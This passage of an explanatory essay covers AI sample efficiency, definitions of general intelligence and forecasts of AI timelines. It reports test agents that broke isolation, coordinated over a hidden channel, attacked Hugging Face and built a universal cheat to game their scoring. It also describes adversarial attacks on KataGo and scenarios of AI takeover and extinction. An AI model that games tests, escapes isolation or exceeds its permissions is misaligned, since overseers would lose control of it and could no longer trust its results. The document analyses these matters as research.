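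Ruthenis also compares the difference to that between a function and a polynomial that approximates it. For example, x − x³/6 approximates the sine of x. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.4792, and the true value is 0.4794. At x = 3 it gives −1.5, and the true value is 0.14. Checking the polynomial only near zero would not reveal how large the error becomes further out. Ruthenis expects approximations of general intelligence to be similarly uneven, very good at some problems and very bad at others, and perhaps unable to move into new fields without help. Still, he doubts that wiping out humanity would require any innovation.

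Ruthenis does not think this outcome is likely. In September 2025 he estimated a chance of about 20% that language models would become transformative, set off runaway progress or kill everyone. The figure for extinction alone would be lower. He expects the growth in computing power to run out first.

A critic asked why anyone would define AGI by its internal workings when people worry about what it could do. The critic proposed that any software able to cause human extinction, even while people tried to prevent it, should count as AGI. Another participant replied that a flight-control program steering a large asteroid into the Earth could kill everyone, even though it can do only one thing. The critic accepted the counterexample.

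The example works because most of the danger comes from the rocket and the people who built it. It shows that destructive power is a bad test of generality, much as Deep Blue showed that chess is a bad test of intelligence. But it doesn't answer the critic's practical point. Ruthenis himself agrees that policy should be largely the same whether or not the dangerous system is a "real" general intelligence. He thinks the distinction matters for prediction, because someone who assumes that a model has human-like generality will expect it to cope with new problems as a person would. If the model only approximates that generality, its abilities may grow more slowly than expected, or fail in unexpected places.

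#### Surviving the catastrophe

It would be much easier for an AI to kill everyone than to also keep itself running afterwards. It would then need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and would have to keep mines and factories going without people. Nobody has ever run them that way, so there are no records to train on. Ruthenis suggests that an approximation might act coherently for long enough to destroy humanity, then lose that coherence over a much longer period.

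Slow learning would probably hurt an agent most here, but it offers people very little protection. An agent that wanted to survive and understood its own limits would have a good reason to keep people alive until it could replace them, but one that overestimated its abilities might not wait.

### Agents that don't learn from their mistakes

The AI safety researcher Tim Hua argues in a LessWrong thread, *Tim Hua's Shortform*, that the first transformative AIs could cause a catastrophe by being overconfident. Even without wanting to harm anyone, such an AI might build a dangerous technology or a more powerful successor because it was wrongly sure that this was safe.

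One reply was that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct for it. FS, a participant in the thread, disagreed. FS sees a reasonable chance ("Maybe 30%?") that the first AIs capable of "scary things" will be much less sample efficient than humans, and so much worse at learning from their mistakes. The scary things include building a more capable successor, doing significant biological engineering and managing a project on the scale of covering the Sahara with solar panels.

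The 30% is a guess about what those AIs will be like, not the probability of a catastrophe, and FS gives no calculation for it. The examples make it plausible that slow learning could matter, because they involve tasks where experience is scarce. An AI can compare thousands of its medical predictions with what happened to the patients and lower its confidence if needed, but it can't build a thousand successors to see how many turn out badly. Even a fast learner would have little evidence about building successors, though it might learn more from a near miss.

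Overconfidence also makes an AI worse at achieving its goals. In another reply in Hua's thread, a commenter points out that a badly calibrated AI would start on plans that were disastrous for itself, and expects the first attempts by AIs to seize power to fail partway through, which would give people some warning. This reasoning applies to a struggle against people, where a mistake can expose the AI, but not to an accident, where the mistake itself does the damage.

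### Opponents who adapt

People under attack fix the flaw the attacker used, cut off its access, stop trusting messages it could have forged, and may shut down whole data centres. Each change makes the situation less like anything in the agent's training. People and AI agents have also never fought a war, so no developer could have trained an agent on records of one. A conflict may therefore be much harder for a slow learner than a job is, because customers don't usually try to make the work unfamiliar.

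How much an agent's learning speed matters depends on how long the conflict lasts. Suppose an agent starts with 60 trained methods of attack, defenders learn to block three of them a week, and the agent works out one new method a week. It runs out after 60 ÷ (3 − 1), or 30 weeks. If it worked out 2.5 new methods a week, it would last 120 weeks, and at three a week it would never run out. But if the original 60 methods are enough to do the damage on the first day, the agent's learning speed makes no difference.

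Viruses show that a very inefficient learner can sometimes keep up with its opponents. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, which changed too little to escape it. Influenza changes so fast that health authorities review its vaccine twice a year. HIV often becomes resistant to a single drug within months, but doctors can hold it back with three drugs at once. If one copy of the virus in 100,000 resists any given drug, and the chances are independent, only one in 10¹⁵ resists all three. Defenders against a slow-learning agent could similarly change several things at once, so that no single discovery helps it.

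### A weakness in Go programs

The board game Go provides the best evidence of what adaptive opponents can do to a highly skilled program. Players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first attacker tricked it into ending the game too early. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained another attacker.

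The new attacker let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a strength well above any human's, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the attacker was weak at Go in general and lost to ordinary amateurs. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it to beat a top program without a computer's help.

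KataGo could not learn between these games because its weights were fixed, so its later retraining is a better test of slow learning. Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer had a small share of its practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) start from positions that showed the trick. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new attacker that used a larger, longer ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move.

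Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker. By the end, it lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A newly trained attacker then beat it 81% of the time, using less than 5% as much computing power for training as the defender had. This attacker did less well when the defender had more time per move. A program built on a different type of neural network had the same weakness.

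The rings all look much alike to people, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. The programs had to learn one version after another. This is strong evidence that a system with superhuman skill can lose to a much weaker opponent who learns faster.

These results may apply less to newer agents. KataGo knows only Go and can't read an explanation, whereas GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games as it played. The results are also from 2024, and later programs may have overcome the problem.

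The attackers were also slow learners. The one that discovered the ring trick used almost 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and it needed an unchanging copy of KataGo to practise against. AlphaStar's thousands of years of self-play similarly depended on a game it could replay. Slow learners can therefore be very good at finding weaknesses in anything they can copy and attack repeatedly in private, which includes a lot of software. But nobody can rehearse against a government a million times, and it may respond after the first attempt. So slow-learning agents are likely to be much more dangerous when attacking computer systems than in a long struggle with people.

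### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI systems, did the investigation with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

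About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The agents' skill at hacking almost certainly came from training, but they also needed information they could only get during the test. No developer had told them about the shared channel or about each other. They discovered both and changed their plans accordingly, which counts as learning under the rule that learning depends on newly observed experience. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the rest, and together they reached results that none could have reached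 alone. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours.

When one agent found something out, the channel also let hundreds of others use it without repeating the work. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection can't do this across species. Foxes, for example, gain nothing when snakes evolve better venom. A large group of agents may therefore adapt quickly even if each learns slowly, as long as they can share what they find.

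The agents did not learn everything they needed to. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI had not implemented, according to METR. The agents had got the idea from a paper describing the test, so a person might well have made the same mistake.

None of this measures the agents' sample efficiency. Nobody gave a team of people the same problem for comparison, and METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs produced such behaviour. If OpenAI's training had rewarded something similar, less of what the agents did was new. METR's researchers also spent only six days at OpenAI and had so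 much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The incident is even weaker evidence about a larger conflict. The attack lasted a few days and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so it did not test how they would cope with defenders who kept changing their methods for months. OpenAI also paid for the computers, and the agents never had to obtain their own or keep them running while people tried to switch them off.

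One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The attack fits the prediction in Hua's thread that early misbehaviour would give people a warning, though these agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. People can prepare for the next attack, but even agents that learn slowly may be better prepared too, because developers will have trained new models in the meantime.

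## How the definition is used in forecasts, and whether slow learners can automate AI research

How capable those new models are will depend partly on whether, and how soon, developers can fix slow learning. Forecasters agree that AI learns far more slowly than people, but their forecasts still differ by decades. Some conclude that AGI is a long way off. Others expect a much better learning method to appear with little warning, or expect slow-learning AI systems to take over AI research and then solve the problem themselves.

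### Three forecasts from one observation

In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. A later footnote gives less than 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034.

Bouchard defines a system as generally intelligent only if it can learn new things quickly from little data, so a large set of skills learned inefficiently doesn't count. Bouchard argues that more training can't make up for slow learning. By Bouchard's figure, AlphaStar played StarCraft II against itself for 60,000 years. That is over 2,500 times the 23 years of practice a person would get by playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. (With Knoche's lower figure for AlphaStar, it is about 570 times.) Bouchard also cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement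 learning for language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. For some skills there is also too little data. For instance, there are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy, because of patients' privacy.

Bouchard thinks that even a system with all this training would be helpless when conditions changed. Some top StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because it kept meeting the same 200 or so opponents in each region, who learned how to beat it. This is anecdotal, but it fits what happened to KataGo.

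These are mostly arguments against scaling. A probability below 1 in 1,000 also depends on nobody finding a much more efficient way to learn in the next seven years, and Bouchard says less about that. Bouchard accepts that nobody knows when researchers will solve problems such as learning from video, which is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that AGI won't arrive by 2032. If the chance of success were the same every year, 0.1% over seven years would mean an average wait of about 7,000 years and a 13% chance of AGI in the next thousand. Yet Bouchard thinks a thousand years of continued progress would surely be enough.

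A better defence of the number is that AGI requires solutions to several problems. If there were five, each with an independent one-in-four chance of being solved by 2032, the chance of solving all five by then would be about 1 in 1,000. But the chances probably aren't independent, because one discovery could solve several of the problems. For example, a method that learned from little data would also make it easier to adapt to change and to work in fields with few records.

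Bouchard's forecast is about AGI by this definition, not about transformative AI. A reader of an earlier essay objected that AI could automate all human labour while being less data-efficient than people. Bouchard replied that AI had not yet replaced most drivers, whose work should be easier to automate than science or journalism, but agreed that an AI able to drive cars, load dishwashers and work on an assembly line would be economically transformative without being AGI.

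Byrnes sees the same gap as a sign that a much better learning algorithm is possible. He argues that if no existing program could learn to drive as quickly as a teenager, even after an equivalent childhood, then brains must use an algorithm that AI researchers haven't found. Somebody could find it, and its effects could be sudden because the data centres built for less efficient methods could already run it. A commenter on *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* has a similar worry, and thinks that current models' weakness at new problems is good for safety only as long as it doesn't create an "overhang", a build-up of unused potential that a single discovery could release.

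This inference depends on the gap being mainly due to the algorithm, rather than the brain's size or what evolution built in. It also doesn't establish when anyone will find a more efficient algorithm. A commenter on *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, agrees that there must be a brain-like algorithm far more sample-efficient than language models, but sees no reason to expect anyone to discover it within five years, unless language models have already set off runaway progress by then.

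Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research first and to match people's fluid intelligence afterwards. In a 2026 discussion, he wrote that he expected full automation of AI research and development in less than 5.5 years, with a 25% chance of it in less than 2.5 years. He expects AI systems to overtake people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after full automation. In a February 2025 interview, he gave a broadly similar forecast of a 25% to 50% chance of full automation within four to eight years.

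On this view, slow learning hardly delays the automation of AI research, because developers can train models heavily on research tasks, as they do on programming. Other commenters reply similarly to Byrnes, accepting that people learn differently but doubting that it matters much when a company can pay to teach an AI something once and then use it everywhere. The disagreement with Bouchard is therefore about what research involves. Bouchard calls it one of the most changeable occupations and says a system that can't adapt from a small amount of data can't do it the way people do.

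### Whether success at more tasks predicts success at new ones

Most forecasts with early dates rely on the growing list of things AI can do. Benson-Tilsen and Demski, who both want AGI research to stop, argued for weeks about whether this list is good evidence for early dates. Benson-Tilsen said Demski gave around a 50% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself without limit by 2029. Benson-Tilsen's own estimate was 0.5% to 1% by the end of 2030. Demski admitted that his views had depended a lot on whom he had talked to last. He tended to expect superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and within ten years after talking to people with shorter timelines.

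Benson-Tilsen thinks people who expect AGI soon leave out a step in their argument. They observe that AI keeps succeeding at new tasks. Many of them accept that it does much worse on tasks that require real novelty, but they predict that current research will soon produce success on those too. He asks what justifies this induction, and says that "obviously" is not an answer.

Demski had begun by observing that OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, wrote roughly like an elementary school student, GPT-3 like a high school student, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if this progress stopped at about the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because people wrote the training data. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

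Demski then argued that newer methods had raised the limit. A model that only imitates text can do at most what people can do and have written down in quantity. Training it on people's ratings of its answers raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. With tasks that can be checked automatically, the limit becomes whatever a program can test. A model could also combine everything already in print. If one paper reports that a drug blocks a certain enzyme and another that the enzyme makes a disease worse, a reader of both can suggest trying the drug. Demski calls the set of all such conclusions the deductive closure of human knowledge, and thinks an AI that could draw them all would already be dangerous. He accepted that the models of 2025 were far from this. They explained category theory, a branch of mathematics, as well as a good textbook does, but made basic mistakes when he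 asked them to apply it in a slightly new way.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the important ability is forming an idea for oneself. He says children mostly work out what a chair is on their own and then learn the word for it, while language models mostly get the idea from people. Demski cited an experiment in which a model was given only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write its code. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a new name to something it already understood. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model formed the idea itself, because a large body of training code probably includes most short functions in some form.

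Sample efficiency entered the debate as evidence of what models lack. Benson-Tilsen listed poor sample efficiency, along with poor performance on new tasks, as a reason to doubt that current methods could produce a strong mind. In another discussion, he distinguished two versions of the argument. The first is that slow learning would make AI research too expensive, because a model would need many times more data than a person to do it. The second is that slow learning is a symptom of a deeper lack, because whatever lets people learn from little data may also let them have new ideas, and a model that learns slowly probably lacks that ability too. He mostly means the second, though he doesn't rely heavily on sample efficiency. He would be surprised by a model that performed like GPT-4 after training on less than ten times as much text as a well-read adult has read, but he wouldn't conclude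 that AGI was near.

Demski once held a similar view, that language models learn slowly because they have to memorise many cases where a person forms one concept. He changed his mind after small models in the BabyLM contest roughly matched GPT-2 when trained on only as many words as a child encounters. Benson-Tilsen replied, "so it does much worse, you're saying?" Demski answered that GPT-2's level was to be expected given the contest's small budgets, and that a bigger effort might reach GPT-4's. Benson-Tilsen has made a prediction that would test this. He doubts that in the next few years a language model will match those of 2025 with 300 times less training data, though he later said the figure should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000.

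Demski compared AI progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam. For a long time the water was less than an inch deep, and now it is several feet deep. Nobody knows the height of the dam, but he thought it would be strange to be sure that the water won't overflow soon. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water had risen because someone had opened another dam upstream, meaning the supply of human text, and that this dam was now fully open. He also imagined someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double repeatedly, from one to eight, and predicts a carriage that can pull a skyscraper. People did build more powerful vehicles, but they didn't use horses to power them.

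The horse analogy is a fair criticism of extrapolating a single method, but Demski was extrapolating what researchers achieve by changing methods. He counted two big changes in four years: the training on human ratings behind ChatGPT and the training on checkable tasks behind reasoning models. One listener had compared the debate to whack-a-mole, because Benson-Tilsen could keep naming things AI lacked and Demski could keep suggesting repairs, but there would always be another problem that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that this worries him about safety, where the first missed problem may be fatal, but that researchers trying to make AI more capable would lose only time, since they can try again.

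Time matters to Demski's forecast, however, because he does not expect spending on computers to keep growing so fast after about 2030. When he wrote, computing power for the largest training runs was growing roughly 3.55-fold a year. Even if that continued until mid-2030, he wouldn't give superintelligence more than a 10% chance without other improvements. He concluded that an intelligence explosion before 2030 would take either one or two more major changes in training or enough progress from scaling alone. In either case, he thought, AI would then have to be good enough at research to do the rest. By the end, he had lowered his estimate from about 50% to about 30%.

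Benson-Tilsen still didn't see how the evidence could support even 30%. He asked for signs that AI is close and signs that companies are working on what is missing, but both are hard to observe. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are probably the best new evidence since the debate. They favour Demski because the games were designed to be new, and the top score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months under comparable conditions. But Benson-Tilsen had expected AI to advance from short, standard tasks with clear feedback towards long and unusual ones. The games are short and give clear feedback, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games. A comparable rise on work that takes months and has no clear measure of success would be much harder for him to explain.

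### Whether slow learners could invent fast learning

Many people at AI companies expect automated research to settle the matter. According to Reed, AI 2027 predicts that full automation of coding would lead within a year to systems vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task. A participant in the discussion with Greenblatt tells the policymakers he briefs that full or nearly full automation of AI research is likely between 2027 and 2029, and that AI able to outmanoeuvre people strategically would probably follow within weeks or months.

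Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody has a good reason to be confident about that last step. If inventing a system that can handle new problems is itself a very new problem, then AI that is good only at familiar problems won't help much. He suspects that AGI won't come from the kind of work language models are about to automate. Computers, compilers and search engines also freed researchers from routine work and probably brought AGI closer, but nobody could have used them to predict when it would arrive.

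Greenblatt understands why his argument looks circular but denies that it is. He claims that much more research of the kind AI companies already do would probably lead to human-level fluid intelligence, and, separately, that AI systems could do this research without having very high fluid intelligence themselves. He doesn't expect them to do it with their present abilities. By the time research is fully automated, he thinks they will handle new problems over a few months of relevant work about as well as somewhat weaker human engineers and scientists do. So he is predicting that mediocre learners with enormous knowledge and many copies, rather than extremely slow learners, will invent fast learning.

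That makes Greenblatt's argument more plausible, but it also means that much of the progress has to happen before the automated researchers take over. When Benson-Tilsen asked how much weight he gave each consideration, Greenblatt attributed about half of his confidence to extrapolating progress towards automated AI research and a quarter to extrapolating progress in fluid intelligence directly. Only the remaining quarter came from the step that Benson-Tilsen calls circular, the idea that large numbers of automated researchers would find a way to human-level fluid intelligence.

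A slow learner can produce a fast one, since natural selection, wasteful as it is, produced the human brain. The circularity objection therefore shows at most that slow learners might take too long, not that they could never succeed. Benson-Tilsen accepts that evolution found the necessary ideas, but says it did so through a very rich search with very rich feedback. He expects people to build AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. Since evolution had hundreds of millions of years, that could still mean centuries.

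#### What kind of research it would take

The policy adviser thinks AI research mostly consists of listing 20 obvious things to try and then trying them. Researchers jokingly call this "grad-student descent", after gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. The adviser had thought of several of the big ideas years before companies got them to work, including larger models, training on automatically generated problems and programs that let a model act as an agent. If enough trial and error will also lead to fast learning, millions of tireless agents should be good at looking for it.

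Benson-Tilsen draws a different lesson from the same history. He says such obvious ideas worked because human text already contained so much that was easy to extract, and that their success tells us little about how to build something that could have produced the text. He thinks the missing ideas are of a kind that most researchers never have and a lucky one has only once, and that ten times as much free time wouldn't make them come ten times as fast. He agrees that AI could speed up the relevant research, but doubts it would more than double the pace.

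The steps that don't get faster limit such a speed-up. Benson-Tilsen's example is a computer program that spends 50% of its time on one step and 25% on each of two others. Cutting the first step to 1% of the original total time makes the program almost twice as fast. Cutting it again, to 0.1%, makes almost no difference, because the other two steps still take as long as before. If AI writes all the code for an experiment but people still have to decide what to test and what the results mean, research will speed up only until those decisions take up nearly all the time.

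Demirer and colleagues' study found that software releases grew much less than commits, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much research it has automated. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it works with, though critics had understood him to mean all code. When he made the prediction, he expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and how its parts should fit together.

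Demski has a better reason to expect a large effect from automated coding. He thinks AI research has always had more ideas than people to implement them. A professor may have a plan for a complete artificial mind that would take several generations of students 30 years to build. If AI could build it in a few weeks, researchers could test many old ideas that nobody had time for, and learn sooner from the ones that failed. He also thinks combining the best ideas from existing papers in one system could produce rapid progress. The AI wouldn't need to be original for this, as long as people have already had most of the necessary ideas.

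The policy adviser argues that at least one of three claims is likely to be true. The first is that AI doesn't need much fluid intelligence to become strategically superior to people. The second is that fluid intelligence will emerge from ordinary improvements to language models. The third is that one or two breakthroughs are missing, and cheap automated engineering would help people find them. He gives at least a 50% chance that the current path leads to strategically superhuman AI with no innovation bigger than the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. His argument is stronger because any one of the three claims would be enough, but the first is the most relevant here because it would mean that nobody has to invent fast learning.

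In his scenario, AI first takes over nearly all routine work, and thousands of the world's best researchers then work on the one thing it still can't do. Benson-Tilsen said he had not considered this before, and that 100,000 people with technical doctorates trying to build AGI would substantially shorten his timelines. He still doubted the scenario. He thought that language models are less useful than it assumes, that people use general intelligence more often in ordinary work, that experts can't move so easily from one problem to another, and that governments might intervene.

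#### Building a course instead of learning quickly

Another participant in the same discussion suggests that AI may be able to work around slow learning even if it still needs many examples. If a model could write its own training tasks whenever it met something new, it could practise on them until it was competent. An AI agent handling insurance claims that received its first claim for an injured racehorse might generate 10,000 similar claims overnight, train on them and process the real one in the morning. Its employer would see it learn a new kind of work in a day from one real claim, although it had trained on 10,000 generated ones.

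The agent might even count as a fast learner if sample efficiency means learning from little experience, as with EfficientZero V2's imagined games. Automated AI researchers would then need to invent only a good way of making courses, which is similar to what Mechanize's engineers already do. The participant who suggested this isn't certain it will work and thinks powerful AI could still be 10 to 20 years away. The invented claims contain no new facts about racehorses, so if the agent is wrong about how vets price an operation, it will practise the mistake 10,000 times.

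### Improving only what can be tested

Reed turns this weakness into a general argument against AI that improves itself inside a data centre. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Automated researchers could judge each new model only by its test scores. As the scores rose, the researchers might believe that they were approaching superintelligence when the models were mainly getting better at tests. In Reed's example, a future Claude 8 tries to make Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States, but can measure its progress only on a test of becoming president, not in a real election.

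Reed compares the result to his experience of playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, but within about five minutes of play it has nothing to do with the actual game. He expects the same to happen to a superintelligence that leaves its data centre after a year of improving itself in private.

Automated researchers wouldn't have to prepare a model for every situation if they could make it a fast learner, because it could then learn the rest as it encountered them. Reed doubts that they could do this in isolation either, because telling which of two methods for continual learning is better requires trying them on a wide range of real problems. Evolution had such a range, since it tested brains on whole lives.

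This part of Reed's argument is weaker than the rest because researchers can measure learning speed on old problems. They could remove a well-understood field, such as contract law, from a model's training data and see how many examples the model needs to learn it, then repeat the test with organic chemistry, Polish and a thousand other subjects. None of this requires new data from the outside world. A method that learned all these subjects quickly would probably learn unfamiliar ones quickly too, although it might fail on those that differ from anything people have recorded. Experiments on learning from little data are also fairly cheap if the models are small, as Vakde's ARC network was.

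Learning that takes months is much harder to test, and it is where models seem furthest behind people. Benson-Tilsen points out that evolution selected equally for mental processes that take half a second and those that take five years, because all of them affected how many children an animal had. AI researchers mostly get feedback on short tasks and small training runs, so he expects them to find mainly the improvements that show up there. If a lab wants to know whether a new method helps an agent get better at a job over a year, it can test a thousand methods at once, but ten rounds of improvements that each depend on the last will take ten years. If the lab can simulate the job at 100 times normal speed, the ten rounds will take about five weeks. The results are useful only if the simulation is good, and for many jobs Reed is probably right that nobody could make a good one without a lot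 of data from real workplaces.

Reed does not conclude that superintelligence is impossible, and he thinks the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years. He expects progress to depend on businesses using AI and sharing the results. If so, he argues, governments are paying too much attention to how AI companies use models internally and too little to who owns the data. But if automated researchers can use old problems to develop AI that learns quickly, companies could make most of the progress before outsiders noticed, and oversight of their internal work would matter a lot.

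### Why the dates are hard to compare

Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreed about what to call the AI they were forecasting. Demski wanted to use "AGI" for the fairly general AI of 2025 and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for the dangerous kind that could do almost anything better than people. Benson-Tilsen objected that half the debate was about whether current systems were generally intelligent, and proposed calling them "LP25", for learning programs in 2025. Elsewhere he uses "general intelligence" in a sense close to Yudkowsky's old definition, which is achievement in many domains divided by the resources used. A system that needed enormous amounts of data to match people would score lower by that definition, but it could still qualify as Demski's ASI.

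The forecasts in this debate therefore concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Whether it requires fast learning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard | AGI | Yes, by definition | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |
| Benson-Tilsen | AGI | Partly, because results count relative to resources | 0.5% to 1% by the end of 2030 |
| Demski | An intelligence explosion | Not by definition | About 30% before 2030 |
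| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | Not at the level of the best people | 25% within 2.5 years of early 2026, about 50% within 5.5 to 6 |
| Greenblatt | Fluid intelligence equal to that of top human experts | Yes, in his use of the term | About 50% within 9 years of early 2026 |

Bouchard's and Greenblatt's forecasts look the furthest apart, largely when Bouchard's AGI is compared with Greenblatt's earlier milestone instead of his later one. They still disagree, since Greenblatt thinks AI is about as likely as not to match top experts' fluid intelligence by around 2035, and Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 at under 0.02%. Benson-Tilsen considers it overconfident to have a median date of 2029, or to give AGI less than a 0.05% chance by 2029. Bouchard gives AGI a lower chance than that even by the end of 2034, which would also be overconfident by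 Benson-Tilsen's standard if the two mean roughly the same thing by AGI.

Bouchard also notes that the median date for AGI is later than 2045 if one uses forecasts from AI experts or experienced forecasters instead of effective altruists. Such a date is evidence about jobs or automated research only if the survey question was about them. Someone could expect AI to do most paid work by 2035 and still answer "2050" to a question about AI that learns any new job as fast as a person.

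Greenblatt warns that the median date for a later milestone isn't the median date for the earlier one plus the median delay. Suppose automated research is equally likely to arrive in 2, 6 or 16 years, and fast learning is equally likely to follow three months, one year or ten years later, regardless of when automated research arrives. The medians, six years and one year, add up to seven. But the median of the nine equally likely totals is 12 years, because the longest delay is nine years above the median delay and the shortest is only nine months below it. Greenblatt's own medians for the two milestones are about three years apart for a similar reason, even though he thinks the delay could well be only months. If his forecast is right, there could be a time when AI systems do all the research at AI companies and Bouchard can still correctly say that nobody has built AGI.
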